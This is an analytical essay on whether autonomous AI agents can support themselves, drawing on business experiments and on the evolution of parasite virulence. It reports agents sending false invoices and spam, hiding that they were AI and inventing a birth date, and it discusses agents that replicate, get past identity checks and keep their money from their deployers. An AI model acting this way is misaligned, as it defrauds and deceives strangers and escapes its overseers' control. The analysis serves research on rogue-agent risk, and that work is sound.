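Other researchers have told agents directly to make a profit. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got a computer, $300, a business account with the payment company Stripe and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None had any revenue, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Model calls cost $2,833.35 and other purchases $359.80, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026). That is about $152 per agent per day, ten times OpenLife's daily allowance.

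Some of the agents sent spam and false bills. An agent running Qwen 3.8 offered to audit software projects, and emailed so many of their owners that its email providers blocked it. Because Stripe would deliver invoices by email, the agent then billed 50 strangers a total of $12,350 for audits they had not ordered. In its recorded reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate sales action. A Grok 4.5 agent sent unsolicited invoices totaling $81 and repeatedly emailed hundreds of people who had advertised for work on a public forum.

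After people complained, Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices, so no victim lost money. But the fraud could have been profitable. The average Qwen invoice was for $247. If two of the 50 recipients had paid that much, the agent would have taken in $494, more than the $456 that the average agent in the test cost over three days. The seven agents also sent 2,797 emails. If each took a stranger ten seconds to deal with, together they took up nearly eight hours.

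A later test had stricter rules and better models. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 to start with, could not send unsolicited messages and had to deliver within 24 hours. In 77 hours, the 15 businesses together made 12 sales, took in $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

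Astra sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it advertised little. Fable made 11 of the sales, for $697.91. Its revenue and losses together imply that it spent about $1,711, so each sale brought in about $63 and cost about $156. All the sales came through Google Ads, where 1.7% of the people who clicked on a Fable advertisement bought something, against about 4% for a typical human-run campaign. At the human rate, the same advertising would have brought in roughly $1,640, almost enough to break even before compute and any extra delivery costs.

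The agents did real work for this money. Fable's customers bought same-day funeral programmes and reports that builders need to show compliance with energy rules. According to GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів*, the models fulfilled all 12 paid orders. But Neon advertised guaranteed delivery of Santa videos before it had hired an actor, and Fable and Neon each once concealed from a customer that they were AI.

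The one business said to be doing well is a much simpler one, an AI-operated vending machine that Andon Labs also runs in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It did badly in its early months in 2025, when the agent repeatedly gave away discounts. In June 2026 Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better. That is the operator's own judgement, without published accounts, but an agent would plausibly do best where it has a single shop that the same customers regularly walk past.

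### Income from speculation

Truth Terminal received far more than all the agents described so far. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, set up this chatbot on X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin and got nothing in return except that the experiment continued. Later that year somebody launched a meme coin called GOAT, Truth Terminal promoted it, and people sent coins to the chatbot's wallet. Within weeks the wallet was worth more than a million dollars on paper. Truth Terminal was never rogue, because Ayrey supervised the account.

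The $50,000 was a gift from someone who could easily afford it. The coins were income from speculation, and to the extent that the chatbot's promotion drew in buyers who expected a profit, its gain came at their expense.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents on Spore.fun, also launched in 2024, that have their own wallets and social-media accounts, launch tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents. Some lines survived and others died out as the market changed, and their descendants came to behave differently from one another. The system runs on a type of secured hardware that lets an agent generate a key nobody else can read, including the person who deployed it. An agent set up this way can keep its money even if its deployer wants it back, but it still depends on new token buyers.

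### How much was payment for useful work

The table leaves out tokens and the vending machine, for which there are no comparable accounts.

| Case | Income | Reported cost | Who covered the shortfall | Kind of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton, one 14-day run | $0 | $39.26 | The user | None |
| Pip on iLands | $70 | Not published | The agent's existing stock of tokens | $50 novelty, $20 unclear |
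| OpenLife | $5 by day 85 | $600 per agent, then $15 a day | The researchers | Service, probably part novelty |
| Absent-owner test | About $5 | Not published | The experimenter | Prizes for AI systems |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | $0 | $3,193 | Bottleneck Labs | Attempted fraud |
| Andon Labs, 15 businesses | $826 | About $3,570, without compute | Andon Labs | Service |

These cases brought in about $906, just over nine-tenths of it from Andon Labs' businesses. A builder who buys a permit report wants the report, regardless of who wrote it. The other $80 went to agents that had to earn money to keep running or behaved as if they did, and most of it probably came from curiosity. Someone who pays $50 for an AI's account of its own existence is buying something only an AI can sell, and sami's book was about AI life. Those buyers may well have been satisfied, so their payments count as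 a benefit to them in the ledger of harms. But income from curiosity is unlikely to last. The first email from an AI looking for work was charming enough to make the news, but before the end of the month Sebo was ignoring dozens of such emails a week.

Qu and colleagues mention an earlier agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They report that some cheap models cost around $1 an hour to run, or about $168 a week, so an agent using one might just have broken even. Readers probably gained little from posts that earned about ten cents each, and the income depended on a platform continuing to pay for mass-produced posts.

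Companies pay large sums for AI work, but they usually choose the task and check the result themselves. The Remote Labor Index tests something closer to what a self-funded freelancer would do. It measures whether agents can complete whole projects from the freelance site Upwork, such as architectural designs and animations, to a professional standard. In late 2025 a leading agent succeeded on 2.5% of them, but that score is out of date because far more capable models have come out since. Even a high score wouldn't show that agents can break even, because an agent can complete a project and still spend more on model calls than the client pays.

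### Whether competition pushes agents towards crime

Better models should find customers more easily, but their competitors will improve too. Dean Ball predicts in Hyperdimensional that agents will bid down the price of online gig work until it pays them only enough to subsist. They will then prefer work with higher margins if they can find it, and crime sometimes has high margins. Ball has in mind hacking, theft and blackmail. An agent can find material for blackmail by searching enormous amounts of data for evidence of affairs and other secrets.

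The bug-fixing agent, for example, breaks even at $3.70 a fix. If other agents have the same costs, a client who would have paid a human $50 can find an agent to do the job for about $4. At that price the agent keeps 30 cents a fix, or $30 a month, and needs a year to save the $370 that a copy would cost in its first month. If one client paid a $247 invoice for work nobody ordered, the agent would gain as much as it keeps from eight months of honest work. It also has little to lose if someone shuts it down for fraud, because honest work earns it only $30 a month after costs.

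Cheaper computing doesn't by itself widen the gap between a rogue agent's prices and its costs, because its competitors save the same amount and can lower their prices too. It does make some jobs worth doing that were not before, and it lets an agent survive on a smaller income. A rogue agent could have higher costs than its competitors, since a company can get discounts for large purchases and buy from suppliers that require customers to identify themselves. If such companies set the price, the rogue agent would earn too little from standard work to support itself.

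Not all work is standard, though, and a market too small or obscure to attract many competitors can keep paying above cost. Of Fable's businesses, the one selling energy reports to builders probably came closest to breaking even. It took in $316 and lost $134 before compute costs, so its revenue covered about 70% of its other spending. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes an even narrower specialist, a network of file-sharing servers meant to earn Bitcoin and buy more servers. A human starts one server, and after that only inherited economic settings control the network. If such software needs no language model, it avoids what is often an agent's largest cost. But its designers tested it on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so it hasn't yet had to find real customers.

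A small market can support one agent without supporting its descendants. If 50 copies offer energy reports to the same builders, they compete and the price falls. To grow by honest work, a lineage would have to keep finding new markets, the skill agents have so far lacked most.

The second half of Ball's argument, that thin margins on honest work will lead to crime, depends on more than margins. Criminals also compete with each other, and people who have seen several false invoices become harder to fool. Providers blocked the Qwen agent's email before the agent had sold anything. Models also differ in what they will do. In Andon Labs' test, Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a form, while Neon invented one twice. A scrupulous agent might run out of money rather than turn to crime, but someone who deliberately releases an agent can choose a less scrupulous model. Ball is highly uncertain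 how much crime to expect, and thinks it will depend partly on laws and institutions. So far, the evidence that honest work pays agents poorly is stronger than the evidence that crime would pay them well.

### Why rogue agents might do better or worse

None of the agents in the table was rogue. Each ran with someone's permission, and someone else covered its losses, so their results could overstate or understate how much a rogue agent would earn.

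A rogue agent would have to do without much of the help these agents had. Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs supplied bank accounts and payment services, and people at OpenLife opened accounts because the agents could not pass as customers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites work by Black and colleagues in which models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but could not replicate from start to finish, partly because of identity checks. Such checks still work in some cases. Microsoft's advertising service blocked Fable's account because Fable had no documents to show. But a model that will make up a date of birth can get past a form that requires nothing else.

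A rogue agent, however, would not face the limits that reduced these agents' income. Andon Labs forbade unsolicited messages, Bottleneck Labs stopped its agents when they began sending false bills, and both tests ended after about three days. Nobody has measured how much an agent could earn from months of fraud, and an ethical experiment could hardly measure this.

The cases that reach the public are also the ones somebody wanted to publicise. Wen attributes the lack of accounts to profitable agents keeping quiet. That explanation is convenient for the seller of the software, but an agent that wanted to avoid competitors or the police would have good reason to keep quiet. A rogue agent selling permit reports under a human name might have satisfied customers with no reason to mention it.

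## Why some biological parasites become less harmful and others do not

Over many generations, a relationship between two species can move towards parasitism or towards mutualism, because both species evolve. For much of the twentieth century, biologists expected the change to go one way. A parasite that kills its host destroys its own food and shelter, so they took severe disease as a sign that parasite and host had only recently met. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* gives this idea its usual name, the avirulence hypothesis, and dates important criticism of it to the 1940s. (Virulence is the amount of harm a parasite does to its host.)

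The trouble with the hypothesis is that selection favours whichever strain leaves more descendants, even if this is bad for parasites as a group. Suppose one strain of a virus leaves its hosts healthy, and each infected host passes it to two others before recovering. Another strain kills half its hosts, but each infected host passes it to three others. The deadlier strain will spread faster.

Some parasites have also stayed dangerous for a long time. A virus that causes fatal bleeding in Pacific herring has probably lived alongside them for several centuries, according to *Annual Recurrences of Viral Hemorrhagic Septicemia Epizootics in Age 0 Pacific Herring*. The virus still causes outbreaks among young fish, probably because each year's hatch adds fish without immunity.

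*Death is overrated* (Kennedy, 2023) credits Roy Anderson and Robert May with overturning, around 1980, the old view that parasites evolve to become harmless. They proposed that harming the host often comes with a benefit to the parasite, such as faster transmission, but that the host also dies sooner and stops infecting others. The most successful parasite may therefore do a moderate amount of harm.

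### The trade-off model

The usual measure of a parasite's success is the number of new infections that one infection causes before it ends. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, write it as

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta S}{\mu + \gamma + v}$$

Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $S$ is the density of hosts that can still catch the infection, so the numerator is the number of new infections per day. The denominator is the total rate at which an infection ends, because the host dies of something else ($\mu$), recovers ($\gamma$) or dies of the infection ($v$). If that total is 0.1 per day, an infection lasts ten days on average. Virulence in this model means only $v$.

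It is convenient to write $d$ for $\mu + \gamma$, the loss of infections for reasons unrelated to harm. If $\beta$ were fixed, lowering $v$ would always raise $R_0$ and the avirulence hypothesis would be right. But a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host may be both more infectious and more harmful. Suppose that transmission grows as the square root of virulence, so that a parasite must become four times as deadly to spread twice as fast. Leaving out constants, its success is

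$$W(v) = \frac{\sqrt{v}}{d + v}$$

and the slope of this curve is

$$W'(v) = \frac{d - v}{2\sqrt{v}\,(d+v)^2}$$

The slope is positive when $v$ is below $d$ and negative when $v$ is above it, so success is greatest at $v = d$. At that point, the benefit and harm to the parasite from a small increase in virulence cancel. Raising virulence by 1% raises transmission by about 0.5%, but it also makes infections end about 0.5% faster, because half of all infections end when the parasite kills the host.

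The table gives the number of new infections each infection causes for four strains, first with $d = 0.04$ per day and then with $d = 0.16$ per day.

| Virulence $v$ (per day) | New infections per day | Total if $d = 0.04$ | Total if $d = 0.16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | **2.5** | 1.0 |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 2.0 | **1.25** |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

With $d = 0.04$, the mildest strain lasts 20 days but spreads slowly, while the strain with $v = 0.16$ spreads four times as fast but lasts only five days. Both do worse than the strain in between. If predators take more hosts, or hosts recover sooner, $d$ might rise to 0.16, and the best virulence would then rise to 0.16 too. A parasite that will soon lose its host anyway gives up less by exploiting it quickly, so higher virulence is favoured when parasites lose hosts faster for reasons unrelated to the harm they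 cause.

The parasite kills a share $v/(d+v)$ of infected hosts, which is one half at the best virulence in both columns. The fatality rate is therefore the same in both, although the parasite kills four times as fast in the second. Cressler and colleagues warn that common measures of this kind can even move in the opposite direction to the model's virulence.

The strain with the highest $R_0$ wins because it can survive on the fewest susceptible hosts. With $d = 0.04$, each infection by the strain with $v = 0.04$ causes 2.5 new infections when every host is susceptible. As the strain spreads, susceptible hosts become scarcer, until only 40% remain and each infection causes one more. Each infection by the strain with $v = 0.16$ would then cause only 0.8 new infections, so that strain would die out.

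### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that transmission depends on virulence at all. Bull and Lauring (2014), in *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution*, point out that if the traits could evolve independently, a virus could become more infectious, longer-lasting and harmless. A moderate optimum also requires transmission to rise with virulence at a diminishing rate. If transmission grew in direct proportion to virulence, success would keep rising with $v$ and the model would set no upper limit on harm.

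The calculation also assumes that the infection has settled to a steady level. Early in an epidemic, when nearly every host is susceptible, how fast a strain spreads matters more than the total number of new infections each infection causes. In the table's first case, infections with the strain at $v = 0.16$ grow by 0.40 a day through transmission and shrink by 0.20 as infections end, a net growth of 0.20. The strain at $v = 0.04$ has a net growth of only 0.12, so the more virulent strain leads at first, although it loses later. Cressler and colleagues describe an experiment with two strains of lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. The more virulent strain dominated early on, and the milder one overtook it as uninfected bacteria became scarce, as a mathematical model had predicted.

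The prediction that a higher $d$ favours more virulence depends on what causes the extra deaths. If predators catch sick hosts more easily, a parasite that weakens its host is more likely to lose it, so more predation can favour milder parasites. Experiments on host death have given mixed results. In several, parasites became more virulent when researchers gave them little time before their hosts died. But when Ebert and Mangin repeatedly replaced 80% of the hosts of a gut parasite of water fleas, its virulence fell. The later explanation was that removing so many hosts had reduced competition between strains inside each host, which the simple model does not include.

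### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The best-known case of falling virulence is the myxoma virus, which Australian authorities released in 1950 to control European rabbits. The virus causes little more than a skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but in European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which is usually fatal. Mosquitoes picked up the virus from the sores of infected rabbits and spread it to others. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that the virus cut rabbit numbers by more than 90%.

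Researchers then collected viruses from the wild for decades and tested them in laboratory rabbits whose ancestors had never faced the disease, so that changes in the wild rabbits would not hide changes in the virus. This is rarely possible with a natural epidemic.

| Viruses collected | Effect on laboratory rabbits |
|---|---|
| Strain released in 1950 | Killed an estimated 99.8%, in about 10 to 12 days |
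| Within two years | The dominant strains killed 90–99% |
| Most strains, 1951–1980 | Killed 60–95%, in 17 to 28 days on average |
| 1990s | Ranged from under 50% to nearly 100% killed |
| Five strains from 2012 | Three killed every rabbit, all by day 13 |

Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, attribute the virus's early decline in harmfulness to how long mosquitoes had to bite an infected rabbit. A rabbit that lived for three weeks could infect more mosquitoes than one that died in ten days. The mildest strains also spread less well, because the rabbit's immune system soon cleared them. The same thing happened in Europe after a landowner released a different strain in France in 1952, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even after the decline, the virus killed most of the rabbits it infected.

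Meanwhile the rabbits were evolving resistance. A virus that lasted three weeks in a laboratory rabbit might last a much shorter time in a resistant wild one, so strains that could suppress the stronger immune response had an advantage. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) reports that most of the tested viruses from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits through an immune collapse resembling septic shock. British viruses evolved to cause a similar disease through different mutations.

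The return of high virulence in laboratory rabbits doesn't mean that wild rabbits now suffer as much as they did in 1950, because rabbits differ in their resistance. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) report finding such a difference by accident, when a new supplier sent them partly resistant rabbits. A 1993 virus that had killed other laboratory rabbits in about 12 days took more than 16 days to kill these. They caution against comparing the old and new figures directly, because the modern viruses often kill by letting bacteria invade the body. In an earlier test, antibiotics had lengthened survival by about as much as the new rabbits' resistance did.

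### Transmission from parent to offspring

A parasite that passes only from parent to offspring (vertical transmission) can spread only when its host reproduces. If it cuts the host's offspring from ten to eight, it also loses a fifth of its own chances to reproduce. A parasite that can infect unrelated hosts (horizontal transmission) may more than make up for the same loss. Vertical transmission should therefore favour milder parasites.

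In 1991, Bull, Molineux and Rice tested how the way a parasite spreads affects the harm it does. They used filamentous phages, viruses that live inside bacteria and usually don't kill them. Their phages carried a gene for antibiotic resistance, which helps bacteria exposed to the drug. The phages that slowed their hosts' growth least took over when phages could multiply only as their hosts divided, but more harmful ones did better when phages could also infect new bacteria.

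Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999), in *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, forced a similar phage to alternate between the two routes, but made each period of vertical transmission eight times longer in one treatment than in the other. The phages with shorter vertical periods, which had to infect new hosts more often, evolved to produce more virus and to slow their hosts' growth more, as the trade-off model predicts.

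A later experiment gave a less clear result. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* describes four treatments, each with 18 populations, in which researchers transferred infected bacteria or their phages to fresh medium 20 times. At each transfer, uninfected bacteria made up 0%, about 1%, about 50% or 100% of the starting population. Unexpectedly, the original phage already made its hosts grow faster under these conditions. The mutualism persisted when about 1% or 50% of the hosts were new, and the infected bacteria's growth improved more than that of bacteria that had evolved without phage. However, phages from these treatments harmed the original strain of bacteria, so part of the improvement probably came from the bacteria adapting to the phages.

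When the researchers added no new hosts, they could recover phage from only three of the 18 populations at the end. This illustrates a risk of purely vertical transmission. Some offspring escape infection by chance, so a parasite with no other way to spread may disappear unless it benefits its hosts enough to compensate.

*Wolbachia* bacteria can spread through an insect population even when they make females less fertile. Females pass the bacteria on in their eggs, and in many species an uninfected female's eggs often fail to hatch if she has mated with an infected male. Infected females can therefore leave more offspring than uninfected ones. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, *Wolbachia* spread more than 700 kilometres through California within a decade, although infected females laid 15–20% fewer eggs in the laboratory.

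Two decades later, Weeks and colleagues (2007), in *From Parasite to Mutualist*, found that female flies from California infected with *Wolbachia* laid about 10% more eggs in the laboratory than uninfected ones. The effect in nature was probably smaller. Vertical transmission should favour this change, which was very fast for a wild population. But vertical transmission does not guarantee that a parasite will be harmless, since *Wolbachia* had spread for years by damaging the reproduction of flies that did not carry it.

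### New hosts, rival strains and survival outside the host

Horizontal transmission benefits a parasite most when new hosts are plentiful and easy to reach, and easy movement between hosts pushes virulence up. Where hosts rarely move, a virulent parasite soon infects all the hosts nearby and runs out of new ones, while a milder parasite leaves more of them uninfected. A shortage of new hosts can therefore push virulence down. Cressler and colleagues report that restricting movement has favoured milder viruses in several experiments with bacteria.

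Limited movement can, however, reduce mutualism. Vostinar and Ofria (2019), in *Spatial Structure Can Decrease Symbiotic Cooperation*, studied digital hosts and symbionts, which are simulated organisms that exchange resources and reproduce. Each organism inherited a number between −1 and 1 that set how antagonistic or cooperative it was. The researchers varied the chance that a host's offspring would inherit its symbiont, and whether hosts placed their offspring nearby or anywhere. When that chance was intermediate, placing offspring nearby led to less mutualism. They attributed this to groups of related hosts getting rid of parasites, which left fewer kinds of symbiont from which mutualists could evolve. In such a simulation, researchers can change one condition at a time, but the result depends on the rules they chose for exchanging resources.

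Competition inside a host can favour more harmful parasites even when all of them would spread more if all were less harmful. Suppose two unrelated strains share each host, both with virulence 0.04, and $d$ is also 0.04. The infection ends at a rate of 0.12 per day, and each strain causes $0.2/0.12 = 1.67$ new infections. If one strain doubles its virulence, it causes 1.77 and its rival only 1.25. If both double it, each causes 1.41, so both are worse off. The host's earlier death gives both strains less time to spread, but only the strain that multiplies faster gains extra transmission. Selection favours more restraint among close relatives, because a parasite that spares the host also helps copies of its own genes.

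Studies of malaria in rodents and of a bacterial parasite of water fleas support part of this argument. Cressler and colleagues report that in both, the most virulent strains did best in mixed infections.

In the mouse gut, removing competitors produced the opposite change. *Candida albicans* is a yeast that often lives harmlessly in people but can cause serious infections, partly by growing long filaments that invade tissue. In *Experimental evolution of a fungal pathogen into a gut symbiont*, Tso and colleagues (2018) repeatedly passed the yeast through mice whose gut bacteria they had suppressed with antibiotics. Mutants that could no longer form filaments took over. These mutants were less virulent, and mice carrying them were better protected against several other infections, in some cases after a single day. In mice with normal gut bacteria, the yeast kept its filaments, apparently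 because they help it compete.

The protection was probably a side effect, since the yeast could reach the next mouse without protecting the one it was in. Selection can also favour protection directly, because a microbe that keeps its host alive also preserves its own habitat. Drew and colleagues describe an experiment in which a gut bacterium of nematode worms evolved to produce more of a substance that suppressed a deadlier infection.

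A parasite that can survive outside its host may lose less by killing it. Cressler and colleagues cite a comparison of 16 human respiratory pathogens, in which those that survived longer outside the body tended to be deadlier. The pathogens that cause smallpox and tuberculosis, for example, survive much longer than cold viruses. But among 16 viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*, the more virulent ones survived for less time. In the simplest models, longer survival outside the host favours virulence only while an epidemic is still changing, though many of the more detailed models predict the effect more generally. Cressler and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested the idea by changing how a parasite spread.

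### How well the trade-off model holds up

Ebert and Bull (2003), in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, criticised a popular application of the model, the hope that reducing transmission, for example through better hygiene, would also make diseases evolve to be milder. They found little theoretical support for this and no empirical evidence. In the simple model, hygiene that halves every strain's transmission rate also halves every number in the table's two right-hand columns, so the best strain stays the same. Hygiene could still favour milder strains through a different mechanism, by making mixed infections rarer.

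Evidence for the trade-off itself is also thin. Few experiments have measured the rates in the model, and many substitute weight loss or anaemia for the death rate. Kennedy cites an analysis of many experiments which found that, within a species, parasites that multiply faster tend to be more infectious and more harmful. This supports the basic link, but the analysis did not generally find the diminishing returns that the model needs. *The Relationship of Within-Host Multiplication and Virulence in a Plant-Virus System* reports no link between multiplication and harm for a virus in thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories. Even in myxoma, researchers first described the benefit of virulence as slower recovery and later added faster transmission, according to *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs*.

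Kennedy's own objection is that most infections kill too few hosts for death to matter much to the parasite. He derives a condition for a new strain to replace an old one when both have the same recovery rate:

$$\frac{\Delta F}{1 - F_{\text{old}}} < \frac{\Delta \beta}{\beta_{\text{new}}}$$

$F$ is the fraction of infected hosts that die of the infection, and $\Delta$ means the new strain's value minus the old one's. A cold virus that kills almost nobody might cause one new infection a day for five days. A mutant that causes 1.01 a day would spread even if it killed nearly 1% of those infected, and one that causes 1.1 a day could kill 9% and still spread. Nobody has seen a common cold virus evolve this way, so something other than the death of hosts must be keeping its virulence low.

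The square-root version has the same difficulty, because it predicts that a parasite at its optimal virulence kills half its hosts. More generally, if transmission grows as $v^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, the predicted share of hosts killed is $k$. A flu virus that kills one person in 1,000 would need $k = 0.001$. Doubling its virulence would then raise transmission by less than 0.1%, which seems too small a gain to explain why flu makes people so ill.

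Kennedy suggests that parasites often lose more transmission because sick hosts change their behaviour than because hosts die. If a cold virus keeps its host at home one day in five and spreads only outside the home, it must spread 25% faster on the other days to make up for it. During the 2009 flu pandemic, people with flu-like illness cut their daily contacts by about 75%. When researchers gave wild mice a substance that made them feel ill, 40% of the mice dropped out of their social groups entirely. Such changes reduce a parasite's transmission as much as killing a substantial share of its hosts would. The lost transmission would limit deaths only if deadlier strains also make people or animals more visibly ill, and researchers have measured this relationship in few diseases.

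The original model does better where infections usually kill. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of poultry, keep chickens alive without stopping them from catching the virus or passing it on. Deadlier strains therefore lose fewer chances to spread, and the model predicts that virulence will rise. It has risen since vaccination began, and vaccinated chickens can spread strains that would otherwise kill their hosts too quickly to persist. *Adaptive virulence evolution* (Alizon and Michalakis, 2015) proposes directly measuring the overall success of strains with different virulence instead of looking for each part of the trade-off. Such a test could show that moderate virulence benefits a parasite even if nobody yet knows why.

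### From parasite to mutualist and back

A parasite can become less harmful without becoming useful to its host. Kwang Jeon studied amoebae that bacteria had infected by chance. At first the bacteria slowed the amoebae's growth and killed some of them. Five years later the infected amoebae grew normally, although they carried as many bacteria as before. Jeon then swapped nuclei between infected amoebae and the original strain, and found that the evolved nucleus could no longer survive without the bacteria. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) counts this as a parasite becoming a mutualist. However, the amoebae's dependence on the bacteria doesn't show that they grew better than their uninfected ancestors had.

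In *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis*, Sachs, Skophammer and Regus (2011) used a family tree of 350 bacterial species to infer how their ancestors had lived. Bacteria had begun to live with hosts at least 42 times, starting as parasites in 32 cases and as mutualists in nine, with one case unclear. Parasites later became mutualists three times, so on this tree mutualists arose three times as often from free-living bacteria as from parasites.

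Sørensen and colleagues misread the same figures as showing that 32 of 42 beneficial bacteria had parasitic ancestors. The 42 cases cover every way of living with a host, including parasitism, and most of the parasites stayed parasites. Free-living bacteria may have become beneficial more easily because many already did something a host could use, such as turning nitrogen from the air into a form plants can absorb.

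Movement in the other direction was even rarer. Of 72 changes in way of life on the tree, Sachs and colleagues found one from mutualism to parasitism and one from mutualism back to living without a host. They also examined 14 well-studied partnerships. Four had broken down in some lineages, and each time the bacteria had gone back to living independently.

These counts are rough because the tree covers a tiny and probably unrepresentative share of bacteria and would not include mutualists that became parasites and then died out. There were also fewer mutualists than parasites to begin with, so there were fewer chances for a mutualism to break down. Drew and colleagues cite one exception, *Pseudomonas syringae*, a widespread plant parasite that probably had mutualist ancestors and acquired the genes for attacking its hosts from other bacteria.

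Bacteria that take a host's food and give nothing back often don't take over, even though they save the resources that helping would use. Vertical transmission is one reason. Another is that hosts can treat their partners differently. Legumes house nitrogen-fixing bacteria in separate lumps on their roots and cut back supplies to those that provide little nitrogen. Because the bacteria are kept apart, the plant can do this without starving the rest. In a survey of 124 species of stinkbug, helpful *Burkholderia* bacteria lived only in species whose guts have small pockets that could separate one strain from another.

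A host with this much control can also take more than it gives. The single-celled animal *Paramecium bursaria* keeps green algae inside it, and in good light they feed it enough that it grows faster than it would alone. But Sørensen and colleagues report that the algae grow faster outside their host at every light level tested. The algae in reef-building corals take 70 to 100 days to double in number, compared with three days when they live freely. The algae may gain protection from viruses or strong light in return, but if they don't, the host is exploiting them.

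## Whether rogue agents would be selected for doing less harm

The myxoma virus became milder partly because rabbits that lived longer infected more mosquitoes. A rogue agent that does less harm might also run for longer before anyone shuts it down, and so leave more copies. The argument that selection would make rogue agents less harmful has four premises:

1. Agents differ in how much harm they do.
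2. Copies inherit the difference.
3. Doing more harm raises an agent's removal rate, the share of such agents that others shut down each month.
4. The extra income from doing harm does not make up for the shorter life.

If all four are true, less harmful lineages grow faster and make up an increasing share of all rogue agents. This can happen even if no agent cares about people or wants to survive.

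### Variation and inheritance

Agents almost certainly vary. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects some companies to tell their agents never to break the law and less responsible companies to tell theirs not to get caught. The underlying models differ too, as Fable and Neon did over the false birth date in Andon Labs' test.

An exact copy inherits its parent's files, including what the parent has learned. The essay *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* describes an invented lineage of freelance programming agents. The first agent keeps repeating itself when it tries to fix bugs, so it leaves its copy a note about logging every attempt. A later descendant finds that low bids win more jobs, and its copies inherit the strategy. Another notices that some clients pay 20% in advance, takes the money and does no work. It has copied itself dozens of times by the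 time the freelance platforms react.

However, when agents call a commercial model, much of what makes them harmful or harmless lies in that model rather than in the files they copy. The files may contain only the instruction "make money", and whether the agent sends false invoices depends partly on the model. If the provider retrains the model, every agent that uses it may change on the same day, whatever its ancestry. Selection could still act on the agents' notes and on their choice of model. For example, a lineage whose files direct it to a model that refuses to defraud people might lose ground to a lineage that uses a model without that restriction.

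Agents could also learn from agents outside their own lineage. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that when improvements spread freely between lineages, the lines of descent become tangled and natural selection has less effect. If a profitable fraud spreads to honest lineages within days, it matters little which lineage invented it. The method then spreads or dies out depending on how profitable it is.

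### An illustrative comparison of growth

Suppose starting a copy costs $2,000, including the money the copy needs until it earns its own. Each honest agent earns $200 a month more than it costs to run, and each fraudulent one earns $1,500 more. Both lineages spend all of this surplus on new copies. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Lineage | New copies per 100 agents each month | Removed per 100 | Monthly growth | 100 agents after a year |
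|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 2 | 8% | 252 |
| Fraudulent, 60% removal | 75 | 60 | 15% | 535 |
| Fraudulent, 70% removal | 75 | 70 | 5% | 180 |

If $s$ is the surplus per agent, $K$ the cost of a copy and $r$ the removal rate, growth is

$$g = \frac{s}{K} - r$$

and the honest lineage grows faster when

$$r_{\text{fraud}} - r_{\text{honest}} > \frac{s_{\text{fraud}} - s_{\text{honest}}}{K}$$

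The right side here is $1,300 divided by $2,000, or 65 percentage points, so selection favors honesty if the removal rate for fraudsters is above 67%. The fraudulent lineage shrinks only if the rate is above 75%. Between those two rates, fraudsters are a falling share of all agents, but their number still grows, and probably so does the number of victims.

The table assumes that every agent earns a full month's surplus before anyone removes it. If the 60 fraudsters lost their servers at the start of the month, the other 40 could pay for only 30 copies, and the lineage would shrink by 30% instead of growing by 15%. The lineage's growth can therefore depend as much on how quickly fraudsters lose their servers as on how many of them do.

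An honest agent in this example runs for 50 months on average and pays for five copies. At 60% removal, a fraudster lasts less than two months and pays for 1.25 copies. The fraudulent lineage still grows faster because its copies come sooner, much as a more virulent strain can lead early in an epidemic. If incomes fall, the honest lineage has the advantage, because it can lose 80% of its surplus before it stops growing, while the fraudulent one can lose only 20%.

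That advantage would be decisive if both lineages depended on the same limited source of income. But honest agents compete for jobs and fraudsters for victims, so one source can run out before the other. If too many agents competed for the same jobs and the honest surplus fell to $30 a month, the honest lineage would start to shrink even though the fraudsters' income hadn't changed.

An agent can also mix honest work with crime. Hendrycks argues that agents with weaker constraints will generally do better because they have more options. One that breaks the law only when it expects to get away with it can do all the work an honest agent does, and take an occasional illegal opportunity as well. In the model, a crime helps the lineage grow if

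$$\text{gain} > K \times \text{added chance of removal}$$

If a copy is caught sending a false invoice, the lineage loses one $2,000 copy, whereas a human fraudster risks prison. A false invoice for $247, like the Qwen agent's, would therefore be worth sending if it raised the chance of removal by less than about 12 percentage points.

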